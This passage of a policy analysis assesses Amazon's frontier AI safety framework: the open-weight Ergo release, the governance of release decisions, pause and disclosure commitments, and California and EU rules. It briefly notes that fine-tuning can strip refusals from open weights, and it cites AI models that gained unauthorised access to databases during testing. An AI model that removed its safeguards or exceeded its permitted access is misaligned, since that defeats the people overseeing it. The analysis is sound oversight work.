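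METR again reviewed the evidence on AI research and again found the model below the threshold. It relied mainly on results from Amazon, but Amazon also gave it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation. That information partly answers METR's earlier concern.

### Ergo and the limits of filters

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can obtain the trained model. Customers can download it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run it on their own hardware, Millward reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). The licence lets them modify, fine-tune and redistribute it under an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

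The framework applies to Amazon's "frontier models", a term it doesn't define. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model" in its launch announcement, so the framework should apply to Ergo by Amazon's own description. It is less clear whether Amazon tested Ergo against the framework's thresholds. The Rundown AI's account of the launch covers speed, price and licensing but not dangerous capabilities. An evaluation may exist or may follow, as it did for Nova 2.0 Lite. The ratings and comparisons from SaferAI and METR all predate Ergo's release.

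Open weights weaken many of the protections Amazon lists. When people use a model on Amazon's servers, the company can check each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Someone who runs Ergo on their own computers gets neither check unless they add it themselves. Amazon also can't monitor those computers for misuse, and if it fixes a jailbreak, it can't make people replace the copies they already have.

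Ergo's safety training remains in the released weights, but users can try to train it away. Testers routinely fine-tune models to stop them refusing, as METR explains, and an attacker could do the same. Amazon says it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning but gives no evidence in the framework of how well this works. It also says there that it guards its weights because someone who obtained them could "remove or bypass existing guardrails", yet anyone can obtain Ergo's weights.

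The safeguards stage can do little for an open-weight model, though this is an inference from Amazon's wording and not an assessor's finding. The decision to release such a model therefore rests almost entirely on the capability evaluation, which would have to show that the model stays below every threshold even after a determined user has fine-tuned it. OpenAI's policy suggests fine-tuning tests when the company plans to release a model's weights, but Amazon's framework has no equivalent provision.

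Amazon could reply that Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. In Amazon's own results, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on several public benchmarks, including the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scores 63.3% to Ergo's 46.2%. If Amazon counts models like Kimi among the publicly available tools, Ergo could stay below the weapons and cyber thresholds. But these benchmarks measure coding, science and office work, so they can't replace tests of weapons knowledge or hacking. The comparison also holds only for Ergo as released. Amazon promises to re-evaluate a model before its own major updates, but other people can now make such updates to Ergo, and Amazon can't recall their copies if a later test finds a problem.

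## Enforcement, oversight and public disclosure

Tests and safeguards help only if someone at Amazon acts on a bad result. Amazon describes fairly well how it makes that decision internally, but it assigns nobody outside the chain of command to check it.

### From test result to release decision

When a model exceeds a threshold, Amazon's testing team reports this to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews how Amazon will measure whether the safeguards work before approving them, and reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on the release.

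Stelling and colleagues give this protocol 75%, which looks about right. Amazon specifies who must hear about a dangerous result, and its leadership must review evidence on the safeguards before approving a release.

The last step is vaguer because "senior leadership" could mean the chief executive, a committee or the same senior vice president who received the report. Amazon also doesn't say who prevails if the chief security officer objects to a release and the others want it.

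The duty to report also covers only results that exceed a threshold, so a result just below it need not reach those three people. For example, Nemesys judged the radiological uplift from Nova 2.0 Lite to be below the threshold. Amazon strengthened its filters anyway, so someone with authority presumably learned of the result, but the framework didn't require the testers to tell the chief security officer.

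### Who can challenge the decision

SaferAI's marks fall sharply once the question is who can challenge the decision.

| What SaferAI looks for | Amazon's mark | Nearest thing in Amazon's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75% | Named recipients, leadership approval, review before release |
| External auditors | 50% | Outside red teams |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | The chief security officer gets the report |
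| Internal audit | 0% | A company-wide programme with "visibility" into adherence |
| Board oversight | 0% | Nothing |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 0% | A "no blame" principle in the security appendix |

The senior vice president who receives the report also runs the team whose model it would delay. An executive risk officer is meant to offset this kind of conflict, and Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in other dangerous industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Amazon's chief security officer could fill this role, but the framework only has that officer read the report and does not give them the power to block a release.

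Many other companies also score poorly in this area. The median mark for an executive risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic documents a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit.

Two of Amazon's zeros are a little harsh, since a bare acknowledgement should earn 10%. Amazon says its Responsible AI Governance Program will give the whole company a view of "adherence to the Framework", which at least suggests some internal checking. But the programme is part of management, and Amazon doesn't promise that it will review decisions independently. Amazon also tells staff "when in doubt, escalate", but this advice appears in a passage on security culture that doesn't mention anonymity or retaliation. The framework gives employees no way to report concerns that leadership has released a dangerous model.

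Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD hosts, gives slightly more detail than the framework. It describes a central governance team that works with others to drive compliance with company policy, and teams that assess whether developers are meeting its requirements. Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework, so they could not count this. The zero for board oversight also applies only to the framework. As a listed company, Amazon has a board with an audit committee, but the framework gives neither of them a role.

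SaferAI's 50% score for external auditors seems too generous. It rests on Amazon's promise to use red-teaming vendors, specialised firms and academics to test the model. An auditor would instead check the company's conduct, such as whether the testing team reported every result it should have and whether leadership saw the safeguards evaluation before approving the release. Nobody outside Amazon has that job under the framework, and Amazon picks the red teamers and decides what they examine. "Partially addressed" (25%) on SaferAI's scale would describe this better.

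The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, which shows that a company can at least commit to them in writing. It also says the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Both criticisms also apply to Amazon, which the institute's index did not cover.

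### A pause on release, not on development

If its safeguards turn out to be inadequate, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has better ones. It doesn't promise to stop training the model or using it inside the company. In some passages the promise is explicitly about public release. A model above a threshold won't be "publicly deployed", and models may not be "publicly released" without safeguards. Other passages mention only deployment, which a generous reader could take to include internal use. Stelling and colleagues give the commitment to pause a score of 25%.

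How much the gap matters depends on the threshold. For the weapons threshold, most of the danger comes from people outside Amazon using the model, so not releasing it removes most of the risk. The model could still be stolen, but Amazon promises to add security measures once a model reaches a threshold, and that promise isn't conditional on a planned release.

Withholding a model removes less of the risk from cyberattacks, because the model can do damage before its release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's AI law, notes that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A capable enough model could do the same during a test.

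Withholding a model from release removes very little of the risk from automated AI research. Suppose Amazon trains a model that can do all the work of its AI researchers. Amazon keeps the model from the public, as promised, and sets thousands of copies to work on a successor. It tests the successor during training and finds that it also exceeds the weapons threshold. Amazon's promise restricts only public release, and it doesn't plan to release the successor either, so it doesn't have to pause before putting the successor to work on the next model.

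Amazon foresaw the danger, since its threshold for AI research covers models that build other models posing severe risk, but the remedy is poorly suited to that danger.

In December 2025, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The policies of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere had none. Meta makes one of the plainest commitments, to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

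That count probably overstates the commitments of Amazon's rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. METR also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with version 3.0. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was urging Anthropic to reverse changes in the new version, so the commitments METR counted may now be weaker.

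A complete halt may not be the best remedy, because it would also stop engineers from testing a dangerous model and building safeguards for it. OpenAI's rule avoids this problem, and Amazon could adopt a similar one requiring approved safeguards before its own staff use a model above the AI research threshold to build another model.

### What Amazon tells the public

Amazon promises that when it launches a frontier model it will publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" in a service card or similar document. Amazon could arguably keep this promise without disclosing scores or methods, by publishing one sentence stating that it had tested the model and found it below every threshold. A promise to publish results would rule out such a brief statement.

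The promise also applies only to launches. If a model crossed a threshold and Amazon withheld it, Amazon would have no duty to publish anything, and the public would not learn that the model existed, even if Amazon was using it internally. Amazon also does not promise to tell a government, whereas Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the standard protections.

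This explains why Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 67% for describing its risks and governance but only 21% for sharing evaluation results. Amazon earned most of the first score by publishing the framework, which lists the three risks, defines their thresholds and identifies who reviews what. The second score depends on what Amazon commits to disclose about future models, which is very little.

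Amazon has published more than the minimum, with detailed reports on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite. The second came about eight weeks after the model's AWS service card, a long delay for a report due "in connection with the launch". Amazon's researchers have also promised safety reports on later Nova models as they become generally available, which is a firmer commitment than the framework's. But the Nova family is shrinking. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported in July that Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to focus on a new frontier-model effort. The open-weight model Ergo doesn't carry the Nova name, so only the framework's weaker promise clearly applies to it.

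Amazon's OECD report adds less than its length suggests, because many answers refer readers back to the framework. When asked whether it reports incidents publicly, Amazon replies that it takes "a structured approach", balances transparency against security, and shares insights with "relevant stakeholders", but it does not say that it does. Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a detailed answer about a pathogen, but a poor one to withhold the number of incidents or the size of the uplift that Nemesys measured.

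Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a much wider range of disclosures. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon three out of 20 points on training data indicators, for naming how it acquires and processes data and the purpose of its synthetic data. Amazon got no points for the size of the dataset, its main public sources or the pay and location of the people who produce data for it. The recorded answer on the computing power used in training is "We do not disclose compute values publicly."

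Most of this has little to do with the framework. A company could publish every result of its weapons tests and still score badly for not naming its data suppliers. But the missing figure for computing power matters, because whether California law covers a company depends on computing power.

### California's law

Amazon wrote its framework as a voluntary commitment. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required "large frontier developers" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework of this kind. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

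The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes two tests for a large developer: very high computing power and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amazon easily passes the revenue test. The computing test requires a company to have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Amazon doesn't publish how many operations it uses to train its models, so outsiders can only estimate the number.

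The computing power used in the main stage of Ergo's training can be roughly estimated as 6 × the number of parameters active at a time × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Amazon's model page lists 598 billion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of them for each token. If a tenth are active, Amazon would have needed about 280 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even if all of them were active, it would have needed about 28 trillion. Later training also counts and could add a lot, but Ergo may well fall below that threshold. A larger model would bring Amazon under the law as soon as training began, even if nobody outside the company knew about the model.

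Amazon appears not to have published a separate framework for SB 53. Anthropic published one before the law took effect, as it explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Amazon may believe that the law doesn't cover it, or that its February 2025 framework is enough.

If the law does cover Amazon, the company's framework looks incomplete. It addresses several of the items the National Law Review lists as required, including risk assessment and the security of model weights, but has no section on governing internal use, which the law requires. Developers must also describe how they have incorporated national and international standards, according to the Governor of California (2025). Amazon's framework mentions the US standards institute, NIST, mainly as a forum for sharing ideas, and in its OECD report the company says it uses international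 standards "as helpful".

SB 53 would also add duties that Amazon's framework lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Large developers must send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also describes this duty. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment results by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a company that published its summary eight weeks after deployment would be in breach.

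These duties would partly fill the gap on internal use, because a state agency would know what Amazon thought the risks were. The duties wouldn't force Amazon to pause anything.

The fines are weaker than they look, partly because the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Amazon promises "appropriate" safeguards, so to prove a breach the state would have to show that the safeguards were inappropriate by a standard Amazon never set. A missed publication date would be far easier to prove. The law may therefore reward companies for making vague promises. In addition, $1 million is a trivial sum for Amazon.

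Under California's AI safety law, whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but private citizens can't enforce the rest of the law, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify as whistleblowers. Many Amazon engineers who noticed a problem might therefore have no more protection than the framework gives them.

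The rules are still developing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. In Singer and colleagues' view, California has yet to decide which companies to cover and how much detail to require in their frameworks. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

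### The EU code of practice

Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories whose models pose systemic risk must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

Amazon may therefore have given regulators a fuller document than the one it published, though there is no public evidence either way. A fuller document would help explain why the public text hasn't changed. It would also mean that SaferAI and METR haven't assessed Amazon's most demanding commitments.

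An outside assessment from 2026 suggests that legal duties can affect what Amazon publishes. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) assessed Amazon's summary in August and gave it 88 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, with full marks for completeness but only 60 for correctness. Eight months earlier, Stanford had given Amazon three points out of 20 for disclosure about training data. The two assessments cover different models and use different criteria, and the EU's template requires less detail than Stanford's criteria do. Still, Amazon disclosed little about its training data while disclosure was voluntary, and it completed the whole template once the law required a summary.

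No regulator appears to have taken action against Amazon over its framework. Amazon appears not to have responded publicly to SaferAI's marks, even though Stelling and colleagues suggested an improvement for each one.
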